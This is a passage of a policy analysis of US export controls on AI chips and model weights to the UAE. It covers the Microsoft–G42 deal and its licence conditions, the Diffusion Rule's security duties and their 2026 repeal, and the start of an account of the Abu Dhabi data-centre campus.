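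If G42 breaks the agreement, Microsoft can impose financial penalties and enforce them through arbitration in London. Microsoft told Reuters that it could then seize G42's assets in many countries without relying on the Emirati courts. This is an advantage over an ordinary local contract, since a judge in Abu Dhabi might hesitate to rule against a company chaired by the UAE's national security adviser. But financial penalties are a poor remedy for stolen model weights, because the thief could still keep a copy.

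The arrangement also makes Microsoft the main inspector of a company it part-owns, supplies and helps to direct. Microsoft has good reason to prevent a leak, because it could lose future licences as a result, but much less reason to publicise a breach it has found and quietly fixed. G42's own incentives probably helped at this stage, because it wanted to build 10 to 100 times as much data-centre capacity as its Microsoft agreement provided for, according to CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, and would have needed American approval for the chips.

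### The planned second phase

In the first phase, G42 could use computing power in Microsoft's UAE data centre and sell Microsoft services that ran on it. Microsoft kept control of the chips. Raimondo told The New York Times that the deal did not authorise the transfer of AI models or GPUs, the chips AI companies mostly use.

Smith told Reuters in May 2024 that a second phase of the companies' deal could involve exporting sophisticated chips and model weights, though he gave no firm timeline and said many details remained to be worked out. Three congressional staff members and another person familiar with the matter said the early talks included a transfer of advanced chips to G42, according to Politico's *Commerce-backed deal with Emirati AI giant sets off alarm bells in Congress* (2024). Smith also said Microsoft would eventually host some of its own applications in G42's data centres,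 according to AJOT's *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in UAE’s G42 in pivot from China*. G42 would then be Microsoft's landlord as well as its customer, and RAND's SL3 does not allow a building's owner to provide the physical security for weights.

Model weights were the hardest part to plan for. Smith estimated that promising ways to keep them encrypted in use were at least a year away. As an alternative, Microsoft had considered a "vault within a vault", which would physically separate the parts of a data centre that held the AI chips and weights, and restrict who could enter them.

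In a data centre with a vault, G42's staff could run the rest of the building while a smaller group, presumably chosen by Microsoft, looked after the vault. That would make it much harder for an ordinary technician to remove a drive or attach a device to a server. The arrangement resembles RAND's SL4 requirement that the machines holding weights have at least their own room. A vault would not stop an attacker who came in over the network, so Microsoft would still have needed limits on outbound data and on how many people could read the weights. It also would not keep out Emirati officials who were determined to enter. Smith described the vault as an option, and Microsoft does not mention it in its 2025 statement.

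At the time, US regulations required an export licence for the chips but did not restrict the export of AI models. A company could therefore send model weights abroad without asking BIS, unless a chip licence or a contract restricted this.

### Objections in Congress, and the replies

Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained to Reuters in May 2024 that Congress had not received a comprehensive briefing from the executive branch. A Republican committee staff member told Politico that Commerce was describing the deal as a purely commercial transaction while Microsoft called it Raimondo's "brainchild". Commerce replied that its authority over the deal was limited to export controls and that several departments would review any future decision about chips.

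Both descriptions could be true, since Raimondo could have encouraged a private deal without signing it. But that meant nobody in government would answer to lawmakers for the contract's terms. McCaul said he would use the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorises the EAR, to review every licence Commerce granted under the deal.

The other main worry was that China would obtain the technology through G42. Marco Rubio, then the senior Republican on the Senate Intelligence Committee, accused Commerce of pushing American companies into deals that might endanger national security. On 10 July, McCaul and John Moolenaar, Gallagher's successor as chairman of the China committee, wrote to the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2024). They alleged that G42 and its affiliates still had active ties to entities linked to China, some of which were working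 to evade US sanctions and export controls. They also noted that the UAE's president had recently discussed AI cooperation in Beijing.

The two chairmen accepted that Microsoft would restrict transfers in the first phase. For the second phase, they wanted "significantly more robust" protections and asked that US intelligence agencies assess G42's links to the Chinese state before the company received any technology, services or research. They wanted the assessment to cover engineering know-how as well as hardware. Alper and Bing (2024) report in *US lawmakers raise worries about China in Microsoft deal with Emirati AI* that, according to an aide to the China committee, the lawmakers expected Microsoft to export both model weights and chips for training models, based on conversations with the company.

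Microsoft replied that it was working closely with the government and that US national security would "continue to be a principal priority". Sullivan's staff said they had kept lawmakers informed of the risks. G42 did not respond to Alper and Bing. In May, G42 executive Talal Al Kaissi had told Reuters that the company had made a "strategic commercial decision" to work with American partners and understood that it had to follow US export rules. The UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, told Bloomberg that the two countries had made substantial progress on controlling critical technologies.

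None of these replies really addresses the request for an independent assessment. G42's promises show what it intended in 2024, but the letter's questions were about its existing relationships. Bloomberg reported that some Pentagon officials also doubted G42 would fully break with China, so the scepticism was not just partisan.

Support for the deal was not partisan either. Ritchie Torres, a Democrat on the China committee, had "complete confidence" in the administration's checks. Mark Warner, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, favoured such deals in principle but wanted the agreement to protect America's most valuable intellectual property. The supporters' best argument was that G42 might well have gone back to Chinese suppliers if the United States had turned it away. That is a good reason to make a deal, but it doesn't show that the terms of this one were strict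 enough.

Smith justified Microsoft's role by saying the US government wanted a "trusted US company" to guard the technology. A month before the deal, a US cybersecurity review board sharply criticised Microsoft over a hack in which Chinese attackers obtained senior officials' data. Microsoft's control of the chips and weights reduces the risk from G42's staff and partners, but not the risk that someone hacks Microsoft.

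Microsoft says that it consulted members and staff from both parties in both houses of Congress while drafting the agreement and adapted it to their suggestions, but does not say which provisions changed. Later in 2024, NBC DFW cited a Politico report that Microsoft was altering the partnership, which had at first involved transferring sensitive AI hardware. The first licence to become public is consistent with that report, because it was for a site that Microsoft itself ran.

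### The licence of September 2024

Since October 2023, the UAE had been among the countries that needed licences for advanced AI chips. Officials had been slow to decide on applications from the region while they worked out a policy for the Gulf. In September 2024, two months after the chairmen's letter, the government approved a licence for a Microsoft-operated facility in the UAE. It is unclear whether anyone had produced the intelligence assessment by then. The public learned of the licence in December from Axios' *Advanced AI chips cleared for export to UAE under Microsoft deal*. Microsoft and the Commerce Department declined to comment, and G42 did not respond.

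The table lists the conditions reported for the Biden-era licences. Microsoft refers to "licenses" in the plural, so its general description may cover more than the one licence Axios reported.

| Reported condition | Who reported it |
|---|---|
| Keep out personnel from Group D:5 countries and people on the Entity List | Two unnamed sources, through Axios |
| Apply the restrictions to people physically in China, the Chinese government, and staff of any organisation headquartered in China | Axios, without a separate count of sources |
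| Keep out individuals under US Treasury sanctions | One unnamed source, through Axios |
| Do not let the facility or its chips train models for people from D:5 countries | Two unnamed sources, through Axios |
| Meet "strong cybersecurity, national security, and other technology conditions" | Microsoft, in November 2025 |

The condition probably covers access over a network as well as physical entry, because it mentions people who are physically in China, and they could not enter a building in the UAE. Axios, however, wrote only of "access to the facility". If network access is covered, Microsoft would have had to screen remote users and administrators as well as visitors.

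It is also unclear whether "from" a D:5 country refers to citizenship, residence or employer. The more specific wording about China suggests location and employer, which would leave open the case of a Chinese citizen who lives in Dubai and works for an Emirati bank. This is a practical problem for Microsoft, whose UAE team of almost 1,000 employees and related staff includes 40 nationalities. A guard can apply a citizenship rule by checking passports. A rule based on employment would be fairer to individuals but harder to enforce, because someone can conceal a second employer.

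The reported training ban is narrower than a ban on all use. Prohibiting training first is sensible because it produces a new model that the customer may be able to take away. But no restriction in the Axios report would stop a Chinese company from paying to use an existing model at the site, unless the broader access restriction did. The operator also has to recognise forbidden training. A large training run is fairly easy to spot because it keeps many chips busy together for a long time, but finding out who ultimately benefits is harder if the customer is a newly formed company in a third country.

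The licence conditions that Axios reported do not include a requirement to check customers. The licence may well contain one, since the bans would be almost impossible to apply without it. But the public evidence for customer checks comes from the assurance agreement, which Microsoft enforces, whereas the US government can penalise a breach of a licence condition.

### The larger licences of September 2025

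Donald Trump visited the Gulf in May 2025, and his officials laid out plans to let Saudi Arabia and the UAE receive hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. The licences were slow to arrive. Smith told Semafor in *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* (2025) that Microsoft was close to running out of computing capacity in the UAE by the time it received its new licences in September.

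Microsoft announced the licences on 3 November and gave the quantities in equivalents of the Nvidia A100, an AI chip from 2020. Under its earlier licences, it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE, in a mixture of A100, H100 and H200 chips. The new licences allowed it to ship the equivalent of another 60,400, using Nvidia's much newer GB300s.

It would be a mistake to read 60,400 as a number of physical chips. Microsoft gives no conversion rate, but TPP allows a rough calculation. An A100 performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second:

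TPP = 624 × 8 = 4,992.

| Licences | A100 equivalents | Aggregate TPP | H100s with the same TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 21,500 | 107 million | 6,800 |
| September 2025 | 60,400 | 302 million | 19,000 |
| Together | 81,900 | 409 million | 25,800 |

Each processor in the GB300 line performs about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of about 60,000, or 12 times that of an A100. If Microsoft used TPP to convert its chips into A100 equivalents, its new licences covered only about 5,000 processors, though other ways of comparing the chips would give a somewhat different number. Nvidia's standard GB300 rack holds 72 processors, so the whole shipment might fill about 70 racks. An inspector could count those in an afternoon and would easily notice if one were missing.

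Semafor described the shipment as nearly tripling Microsoft's computing power in the UAE. The new allowance is about 2.8 times the earlier stock, so delivery would make the total about 3.8 times as large.

Far less is public about the conditions of the 2025 licences than about those of 2024. Microsoft says that the government based them on "updated and stringent technology safeguards". Smith told Semafor that the work behind them included meeting cybersecurity and physical security requirements. Neither description specifies what changed. The safeguards may have included stricter rules on entry, better monitoring of the chips or protection for weights, but there is no public evidence for any of these. No one has reported whether the government kept the 2024 bans on entry and training.

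The approval was also a political exception, because Trump had said that Nvidia's most advanced chips would not leave the United States, according to Associated Press' *Microsoft to send Nvidia’s top AI chips to the UAE* (2025). G42 was still waiting for its own licence that November, although Smith said it had made "enormous progress" with the systems it needed to comply with US law, according to ARY News' *Microsoft to invest over $15 billion in UAE, secures US export licenses*. In July 2026 the US government lifted the licence requirement for Microsoft and other large American companies in the UAE, as Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* reported.

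### Have model weights gone to the UAE?

Data centres that Microsoft runs in the UAE very probably hold model weights. The company says it uses its chips there to provide access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, open-source developers and Microsoft. If those models run on the UAE chips, as Microsoft's statement implies, at least one working copy of each model's weights is in the country.

A thread on Microsoft's public support forum offers some further evidence about OpenAI's models. In *Request for Confirmation on Data Residency for Azure OpenAI PTUs in UAE*, Ramakrishnan (2025) asked whether all processing would stay within UAE North, one of Microsoft's data-centre regions, if a customer reserved capacity there. An anonymous reply, which Ramakrishnan accepted, said that the service was designed to run the models inside the UAE North data centre, although some monitoring data might leave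 the country. This is weaker evidence than an official statement, and Microsoft could have changed the arrangement since.

Microsoft also planned to process requests to its Copilot assistant in its Dubai and Abu Dhabi data centres from early 2026, according to Zawya's *Microsoft announces in-country data processing for Microsoft 365 Copilot in UAE*. This means running the model there, so the plan would put its weights at those sites too.

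A transfer of weights to G42 does not appear to have happened. Microsoft's 2025 statement describes the partnership at length but does not mention a transfer. It describes G42 as a partner in serving Emirati organisations, a role that does not require G42 to hold the weights. G42 later obtained advanced chips in its own right, so the chip part of the second phase went ahead by another route. According to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026), G42's current chip access expires in April 2027 unless it becomes a US company or the US Commerce Department renews its approval.

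Microsoft has more control over model weights on its own servers than it would over a copy held by G42. It can delete or replace the weights on its servers and decide who administers those servers, whereas with G42's copy it would have to rely on contractual rights and an arbitration clause. The difference in physical security is smaller, because weights on a Microsoft server in Abu Dhabi are still within the Emirati state's reach. The debate in 2024 was mostly about who would own the technology, with less attention to where the machines would be located.

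### What an outsider can check

Outsiders can confirm very little about compliance. The investment, Smith's seat on the board and the broad scale of the chip licences are well documented, but the chip quantities come from Microsoft. A journalist could compare them with a site's power use or satellite pictures, but this would give at best a rough upper limit on the number of chips. Neither would show who had entered the server room or trained a model.

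The US government is in a better position because BIS knows the conditions and can ask Microsoft for records. Microsoft can audit G42, but nobody else could judge how thorough its audit reports were unless they were public. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic could negotiate rights to inspect the servers that run their models, though there is no public sign of whether they have. G42 is also testing a monitoring system for its own chips, but that system covers a different set of machines. The UAE government promotes it in the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*.

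The government granted Microsoft larger licences a year after the first, which is weak evidence of good compliance. Officials would probably have refused if they had found chips missing or a Chinese company training models at the site, but the second approval came from a new administration that wanted to expand chip sales to the Gulf. The approval also does not rule out undetected breaches.

Microsoft and BIS could state whether the entry ban depends on citizenship or employer, whether a barred company may use existing models, and how often someone independent of both Microsoft and G42 inspects the site. These details would make the arrangement easier to judge without being useful to an attacker. Readers currently have to rely on Microsoft's own account of whether it has kept to its licences.

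## The validated end-user programme and the AI Diffusion Rule, 2024 to 2026

In October 2024, a month after the government approved Microsoft's first publicly known licence, BIS opened an approval programme for foreign data centres. Most of the programme's terms were in public regulations, unlike Microsoft's licence conditions. In January 2025 BIS rebuilt the programme as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, with a long list of security duties. BIS never enforced the rule, and in November 2026 it removed both the rule and the programme. The text is still a good public guide to what the US government thought a foreign AI site needed.

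### The data-centre programme of October 2024

BIS already had a validated end-user programme, but only for recipients in China and India, such as a Boeing composites company in Tianjin. The Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) opened the programme to data centres in every country where advanced chips needed a licence, except countries under a US arms embargo. Approval covered chips and most of the other controlled equipment a data centre needed. A company that BIS turned down could still apply for ordinary licences.

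Applicants had to disclose a great deal. The original wording of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* asked for, among other things:

- physical and network security at each location, and the rules on which employees could enter or log in
- current and potential customers, unless a law or exceptional circumstances prevented it
- business or corporate ties to any government or military organisation, and to parties on the Entity List or the Military End-User List
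- an information-security plan, with an estimate of how much computing power each use required
- a plan to keep Chinese equipment and vendors out of the site and its supply chain

The estimate of computing power helps officials spot requests for more chips than a company appears to need. If a company asks for 20,000 chips but its stated uses need 5,000, an official can ask who will use the rest.

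A committee from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State Departments reviewed each application. It looked at the company's record on export controls, its ability to prevent misuse and the host country's export controls. It also considered whether the host government had given the United States assurances about the safe and secure use of the technology. A company ready to build in Saudi Arabia would therefore have depended on talks between the Saudi and American governments, over which it had no control.

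BIS could tailor the conditions of an approval to the risks of the site. Its examples included security requirements, a ban on access for people who worked for countries or organisations of concern, and a ban on selling those customers computing power above set thresholds. The access ban resembles the one Axios reported for Microsoft's licence. BIS listed the limit on selling computing power two years before the remote-access rule, but the limit would have bound only companies that applied for approval.

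Every six months, the data centre had to report its chip inventory, when the chips arrived and who received them, its customers, and how each customer used the computing power. It also had to report material changes promptly and agree to on-site reviews by US officials. BIS could revise, suspend or revoke the approval. But under the regulations, if BIS later dropped the licence requirement for an item, the data centre no longer had to follow the conditions attached to that item. A later administration could therefore end the security terms by removing the licence requirement for unrelated reasons.

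It is unclear whether BIS ever approved a data centre. BIS would normally have added an approved company's name to a public list in the regulations. It expected only about ten applications, and the programme ran in its original form for less than four months, leaving very little time to collect assurances from foreign governments.

### A worldwide licence requirement

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) required a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to any country, with exceptions. It divided the world into three groups. Eighteen allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, had the easiest access. Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo faced a presumption that licences would be denied. All other countries, including the UAE, India and Poland, were in between.

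For each country in the middle group, BIS would normally approve licences until the chips' total processing performance (TPP) reached 790 million for 2025 to 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. After that it would refuse them. A government that gave the United States security assurances could have its quota doubled. Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per recipient a year, or about 1,700 H100s, did not need a licence.

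Chips that went to a validated end user did not count towards the country's quota. For a company that wanted a large site in the Gulf, this made validated status much more valuable than it had been in October 2024.

BIS split validated end-user status into a universal version and a national one. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*, the split reflected the fact that different companies may own a data centre's building, guard it, own the chips and control access to the computing power.

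| | Universal status | National status |
|---|---|---|
| Who could hold it | Companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in the United States or the 18 allies | Companies from other countries too, except Macau and Group D:5 |
| Where it applied | Every country except Macau and Group D:5 | One country per approval |
| Limit on computing power | A share of the company's own total | A fixed amount that rose over time |
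| Host government | Could lose BIS's permission to host the company if an agreement with the United States ended | Needed an arrangement with the United States |
| Customer list for BIS | Not in regular reports | In the application and every half-yearly report |

The owner of the chips had to apply, and any separate operator needed the same kind of status. At the Gulf site in the earlier example, the American cloud company owned and ran the servers, so one universal approval would have been enough. If the local property firm had bought them instead, it could not have used the American company's approval, and both companies would have needed national status.

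BIS was to decide complete universal applications within 30 days, "as appropriate". After approval, the company had to give 180 days' notice before the first chips went to a data centre in a new location. BIS could not add its own conditions to the original approval beyond the published guidelines. This removed much of the freedom to tailor terms that BIS had kept in October, but it let every applicant read the rules in advance.

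### Where a company with 100,000 chips could put them

American companies with universal status had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and at least 75 per cent in the United States and the 18 allied countries together. They could place no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside that group. Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s:

| Location | Limit | Number of H100s |
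|---|---|---|
| United States | At least 50% | At least 50,000 |
| United States and the 18 allies together | At least 75% | At least 75,000 |
| All other permitted countries together | At most 25% | At most 25,000 |
| Any one of those other countries | At most 7% | At most 7,000 |

The company would need sites in at least four countries to use its full allowance of 25,000. Three sites of 7,000 come to 21,000, which leaves 4,000 for the fourth.

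It could go slightly above 7,000 by buying new chips for a site instead of moving old ones, because each purchase also raises its total. With 100,000 chips elsewhere, it could install x chips in one country, where:

x ≤ 0.07 × (100,000 + x), so x is at most 7,526.

After that, every extra chip in the country would require about 13 more somewhere else.

The rule counted TPP, so each newer, more powerful chip used more of the allowance. Nvidia's GB300 has roughly 60,000 TPP, so the same company could add only about 2,000 of them in one middle-group country. By the earlier estimate, Microsoft's licences for the UAE came to 409 million TPP. To keep that within 7 per cent of its worldwide total, Microsoft would have needed about 5.8 billion TPP overall, equal to some 369,000 H100s. A company of its size could probably have reached that total, but a smaller American cloud company could not have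 built the same site.

National status would have allowed a company to have about 1.58 billion TPP, or 100,000 H100s, in one country by the end of 2025, and about 320,000 H100s by 2027. An Emirati company with national status could have put 100,000 H100s in Abu Dhabi, while an American company with universal status would have needed a total fleet of more than 1.4 million to do the same. This is odd, because the rule otherwise treated American companies as more trustworthy. However, the Emirati company would have faced closer checks on its customers and would first have needed an agreement between the American and Emirati governments.

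The percentages limit how much computing power one host government could seize, and they keep most of the capacity in the United States and allied countries. They do not measure how well a company protects a site, so a badly guarded building with 6,000 chips would still have met the limit.

### The security duties

The rule's guidelines for validated data centres applied to both kinds of status. Much of their content came from existing US government standards, and they also included duties specific to AI chips.

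Server halls could not have windows. A site needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or a perimeter alarm with a 15-minute response. The building had to meet three sections of a Defense Department construction standard. The operator needed hardware and software to detect and defeat tampering, as well as procedures "to address and prevent seizure of chips". The guidelines do not explain how a private company could stop a host government from taking its chips. The company could plan to erase the model weights and keys, but the government would still have the hardware.

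The rule's cybersecurity baseline was FedRAMP High, or something very close to it. FedRAMP is the programme through which the US government approves cloud services for its agencies, and High is its strictest level. The rule required data centres to follow NIST 800-53, a government catalogue of security controls, in a way "consistent with the security requirements associated with FedRAMP High", and added nine controls from the same catalogue. The wording did not require a site to obtain its own FedRAMP approval, which would have made little sense for a data centre in Abu Dhabi with no American agencies as customers.

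An outside assessor had to certify compliance every year. The assessor needed FedRAMP accreditation and previous experience certifying a cloud provider at the High level. Requiring an outside assessment was stricter than Anthropic's ASL-3 policy, under which the company judged its own measures. The operator also had to treat advanced model weights and proprietary training methods as high-impact information, the government's most protected category, and to analyse who might attack the site, how, and with what consequences.

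FedRAMP High is a demanding standard, but it is designed to protect federal data in commercial clouds. An operator could pass the annual assessment without showing that its site could withstand attacks by the state actors in RAND's upper security levels. The duties on tampering and seizure partly addressed this weakness.

The company needed a record of meeting personnel security standards or a credible plan to meet them. Its staff could not have professional ties to military or military-intelligence end users, as defined in the EAR. The company needed authorisation from BIS to transfer chips to anyone, of any nationality, who worked for a government in Group D:5 or a party on the Entity List. This restriction therefore depended on a person's employer, a point that the reports on Microsoft's licence left unclear. Citizenship was a factor in a separate review of whether the company's owners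 or senior managers were open to influence from China or another restricted country.

The supply-chain terms were narrower than the October programme's plan to exclude all Chinese equipment. A company had to show that it no longer depended on advanced AI chips and certain networking equipment from restricted-country companies, or on equipment and services that the US communications regulator had listed as security risks. It could presumably still buy Chinese cooling systems, despite RAND's warning about such systems.

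The company also had to follow US restrictions on investment in Chinese technology, even if it was not American. It had to tell the government about its joint ventures with companies from restricted countries and about any stakes those companies held in it, except very small holdings in some listed companies. These disclosures would have been substantial for an applicant with G42's history.

The customer rules mainly concerned training. Unless BIS agreed, a validated company could not train the most advanced closed models outside the allied group, or rent out computing power for such training to a company from outside it. It could fine-tune them there using up to a quarter of the computing power used for the original training. It could also sell access to finished models, or rent out computing power to run them. The rule did not restrict these services because the government had not restricted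 them inside the United States. Under this provision, a Chinese company could still have rented chips to run a model, though bans on military use, surveillance and other human-rights abuses would have applied.

The Diffusion Rule required American companies to give less information about their customers than the October programme had. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748*, as amended in January 2025, required customer lists only from applicants for national status. The half-yearly reports no longer had to describe how customers used the computing power. A company with universal status still had to check its end users and keep records for five years, but it had to show them to BIS only on request. This was probably a concession to cloud companies, which dislike giving out customer lists, and it would have made it harder for BIS to spot a barred customer.

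Chip reporting requirements, by contrast, expanded. Each company now had to account for all its chips at each facility, including failed or missing ones. Read literally, one clause requires a count of chips installed in allied countries but not in the middle group. This was probably a drafting mistake, since the next clause requires total computing power for both groups. Applicants for national status also had to explain how they would verify that chips had not left the country, for example by measuring how quickly the chips responded to signals from nearby secure servers.

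### Model weights as a controlled export

The Diffusion Rule's entry for model weights, under the classification number 4E091, covered closed models, whose developers had not published the weights, if training had taken at least 10^26 operations. That is an enormous number, but large companies could reach it quickly. Assume that an H100 performs about 400 trillion useful operations a second in training, or 40 per cent of its top 16-bit speed. For the company with 100,000 of them:

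10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

With the 7,000 chips it could keep in one middle-group country, the same training run would take more than 13 months. The location limits therefore reinforced the ban on training such models there.

Open models were exempt, since requiring a licence for a file that anyone can download would not protect it. The exemption also raised the threshold for closed models, which were not controlled if their training had used fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model on common benchmarks. For example, if someone published a model as capable as a closed one that needed 3 × 10^26 operations, closed models trained with fewer operations than that would no longer be controlled. The rule did not require the published model to be American, so a strong Chinese release could have lifted US controls on American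 weights.

Developers could work out for themselves whether the entry covered a model or ask BIS to confirm it. Two honest companies could easily have reached different answers, because it is hard to estimate how much computing it would take to match another developer's model, especially if that developer used better methods or has not published its training details.

The control on model weights also applied to weights that a company produced in a foreign data centre with controlled American chips. It covered versions that the company later fine-tuned or compressed, so a 4-bit copy needed the same permission as the original. Companies needed a licence to export controlled weights to any country, with a presumption of denial for users from outside the United States and the allied group.

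A fairly generous exception let American companies send controlled weights without a licence to their own operations in any country outside Macau and Group D:5, as long as the facility storing the weights met three paragraphs of the security guidelines. One paragraph required the FedRAMP High baseline, including its guards, assessor and tamper detection, and another covered cybersecurity specific to AI. The facility did not need validated status. The same condition applied in London and Abu Dhabi, so the rule did not require extra security where the developer might trust the host government less.

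Validated companies could also use a facility that an allied company operated but a local landlord owned. The rule let foreign staff read the weights without a licence if they were permanent regular employees of American or allied companies. A local contractor's technicians would not have qualified through their own employer, so the cloud company might well have needed a licence to let them read the weights. This would have encouraged it to keep the sensitive jobs for its own staff.

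Companies had to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025, but with the three security paragraphs only from 15 January 2026. Even if BIS had enforced the rule on schedule, an American company could have kept weights in the Gulf for another eight months before the baseline applied.

### The case for the rule and the protests against it

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) justified the rule by citing assessments by US intelligence and the Department of Homeland Security that advanced AI models could make weapons of mass destruction easier to develop, support cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. The same models could bring large economic and social benefits if trusted companies ran them under secure conditions, so the bureau wanted to allow exports to sites that met its terms and restrict the rest.

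The rule had other advantages. Its terms were public and applied to every company with the same status, so journalists, competitors and foreign governments could have seen what an operator had promised. An outside assessor would have checked the security baseline, and protecting model weights would have been a legal duty, not just company policy. The promise of more chips also gave operators a reason to improve security before they built, when changes such as leaving out a window or adding a second wall are cheaper.

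Industry and US partners and allies protested against the rule, according to Morrison Foerster. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) received 67 comments on it. Companies found it burdensome. A validated operator had to send BIS inventory reports on 15 January and 15 July and chip counts on 1 February and 1 August, and notify it of new sites and of transfers between countries. A company that wanted to expand in India had to work out how that would change its percentages everywhere else. Smaller cloud companies had the most reason to object, because the limits were a share of what they already owned.

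Allies had reason to object to the country list. It included only 10 of the European Union's 27 members, so Germany had easy access while Poland and Portugal faced quotas. The rule set no criteria for joining the list, so the excluded governments could reasonably ask why their neighbours deserved more trust. A middle-group government could have its quota doubled by giving assurances, but not removed.

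Quotas also created a security risk, because they might push governments towards Chinese suppliers, the same worry that had favoured the G42 deal. This counts against the country quotas more than against the security duties, since BIS could have required guards and annual assessments without limiting how many chips a country received. Because BIS had tied the two together, it abandoned the security duties along with the quotas.

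### Eighteen months without enforcement

On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it planned to rescind and replace the rule. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited "burdensome" regulatory requirements and issued three guidance documents that focused more narrowly on China's access to chips, according to Kharon, a research firm. The rule had legally been in effect since January, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. The announcement did not change the regulations.

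Companies had to decide for themselves how much of the unenforced rule to follow. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked the head of the Government Accountability Office in November 2025 to determine whether the press release was itself a "rule". US agencies have to send new rules to Congress, which can vote to overturn them.

When an agency declines to enforce a ban, companies can do what the ban forbids, but it is less clear what non-enforcement means for an approval programme. The January 2025 application requirements were still in the regulations in June 2026. Data centre operators seeking validated status could read what they had to submit, but they could not know whether BIS would apply the location limits or the FedRAMP baseline, so most companies would sensibly have applied for an ordinary licence instead.

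BIS's decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule also raised doubt about the licence requirement for Chinese companies outside China, which dated from November 2023. The Diffusion Rule had narrowed that requirement to less powerful chips, because its new worldwide requirement covered the most powerful ones. Once BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, it was no longer obvious that any enforceable rule prevented a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia from buying the most powerful chips. BIS did not confirm that the 2023 requirement remained in force until 31 May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

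BIS had tried to replace the rule earlier that year. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that BIS sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House's regulatory office on 26 February and had withdrawn it by 13 March. The official plan was to rescind portions of the Diffusion Rule and issue "a more streamlined framework" for the secure deployment of American AI abroad. That wording suggests some security duties might have survived in a lighter form, though a one-paragraph plan is weak evidence.

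### What the repeal removed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally repealed the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 as part of the remote-access rule, in which it states that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". According to Holland & Knight, the repeal also removed the validated end-user authorisation for data centres, the control on model weights and the licence exceptions for allies and small orders. BIS kept the Diffusion Rule's broad claim of jurisdiction over foreign-made advanced chips, so it still has the legal authority to attach obligations to chips almost anywhere. It also kept an exception for companies that help to manufacture these chips.

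Most of the duties on the sites themselves have gone from the general regulations. Some could return in individual cases:

| Duty with no general export rule behind it | What could still impose it |
|---|---|
| FedRAMP High baseline with a yearly outside assessment | Licence condition or contract |
| Guards, windowless server halls, tamper detection and plans against seizure | Licence condition or contract |
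| Secure storage of model weights abroad | Licence condition, contract or the developer's own policy |
| Keeping Chinese AI chips and networking equipment out of the site | Licence condition or contract |
| Review of Chinese ownership or influence over the operator | Licence review |
| Limits of 50, 25 and 7 per cent on where companies put their chips | Licence decisions, one shipment at a time |
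| Half-yearly chip counts and standing consent to on-site reviews | Licence condition |
| Host-government assurances before a site gets approval | Agreement between governments |

Customer checks are the main exception, because the remote-access rule made them stricter. WilmerHale notes that the rule's threshold of 12 million TPP is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule let companies ship as a small order without a licence. An operator that rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company now has to consider US export law. If the same operator leaves an American developer's weights on an unguarded server in a country where its chips need no licence, it may break its contract with the developer but probably breaks no general US export rule.

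## The Abu Dhabi campus and the chip authorisations for G42 and Humain

Donald Trump and the UAE's president attended the launch of a planned 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025, two days after the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule. The rule had set out operators' security duties in public regulations, but the US government negotiated those for the campus with the UAE and individual companies, and has published very little of what they agreed. Morgan Lewis noted in February 2026 that the Trump administration was applying many of the rule's controls and customer checks case by case.

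### The framework of May 2025

The two governments called their agreement the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. G42 would lead a group of companies, including American partners, in building AI infrastructure in both countries, according to the US Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025).

The UAE promised to prevent the diversion of American technology and to work with the United States on stricter know-your-customer checks. Economy Middle East reported that the campus's computing power is "reserved for U.S. hyperscalers [the largest cloud companies] and approved cloud service providers". The UAE also promised to align its national security regulations more closely with American ones, and to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as its own (KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*).

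A draft deal would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year until at least 2027, two people familiar with it told Reuters (Malay Mail, 2025). G42 would get 100,000 of them and American companies the rest. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said American companies would operate the data centres in the UAE, but he can't have meant this to cover every chip, because the draft had already set some aside for G42.

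If those chips were GB300s, at about 60,000 TPP each, a year's imports would total 30 billion TPP. The Diffusion Rule's basic quota for a country like the UAE was 790 million TPP over three years, although chips for validated data centres did not count towards it. Neither government appears to have published the split, so the figures come from unnamed sources.

### Who builds, owns and runs the campus

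The campus covers about 26 square kilometres. Its first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster expected to cost $30 billion, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

| Role | Whole campus | Stargate UAE |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | G42 and American partners | G42, with its affiliate Khazna Data Centers putting up the first buildings |
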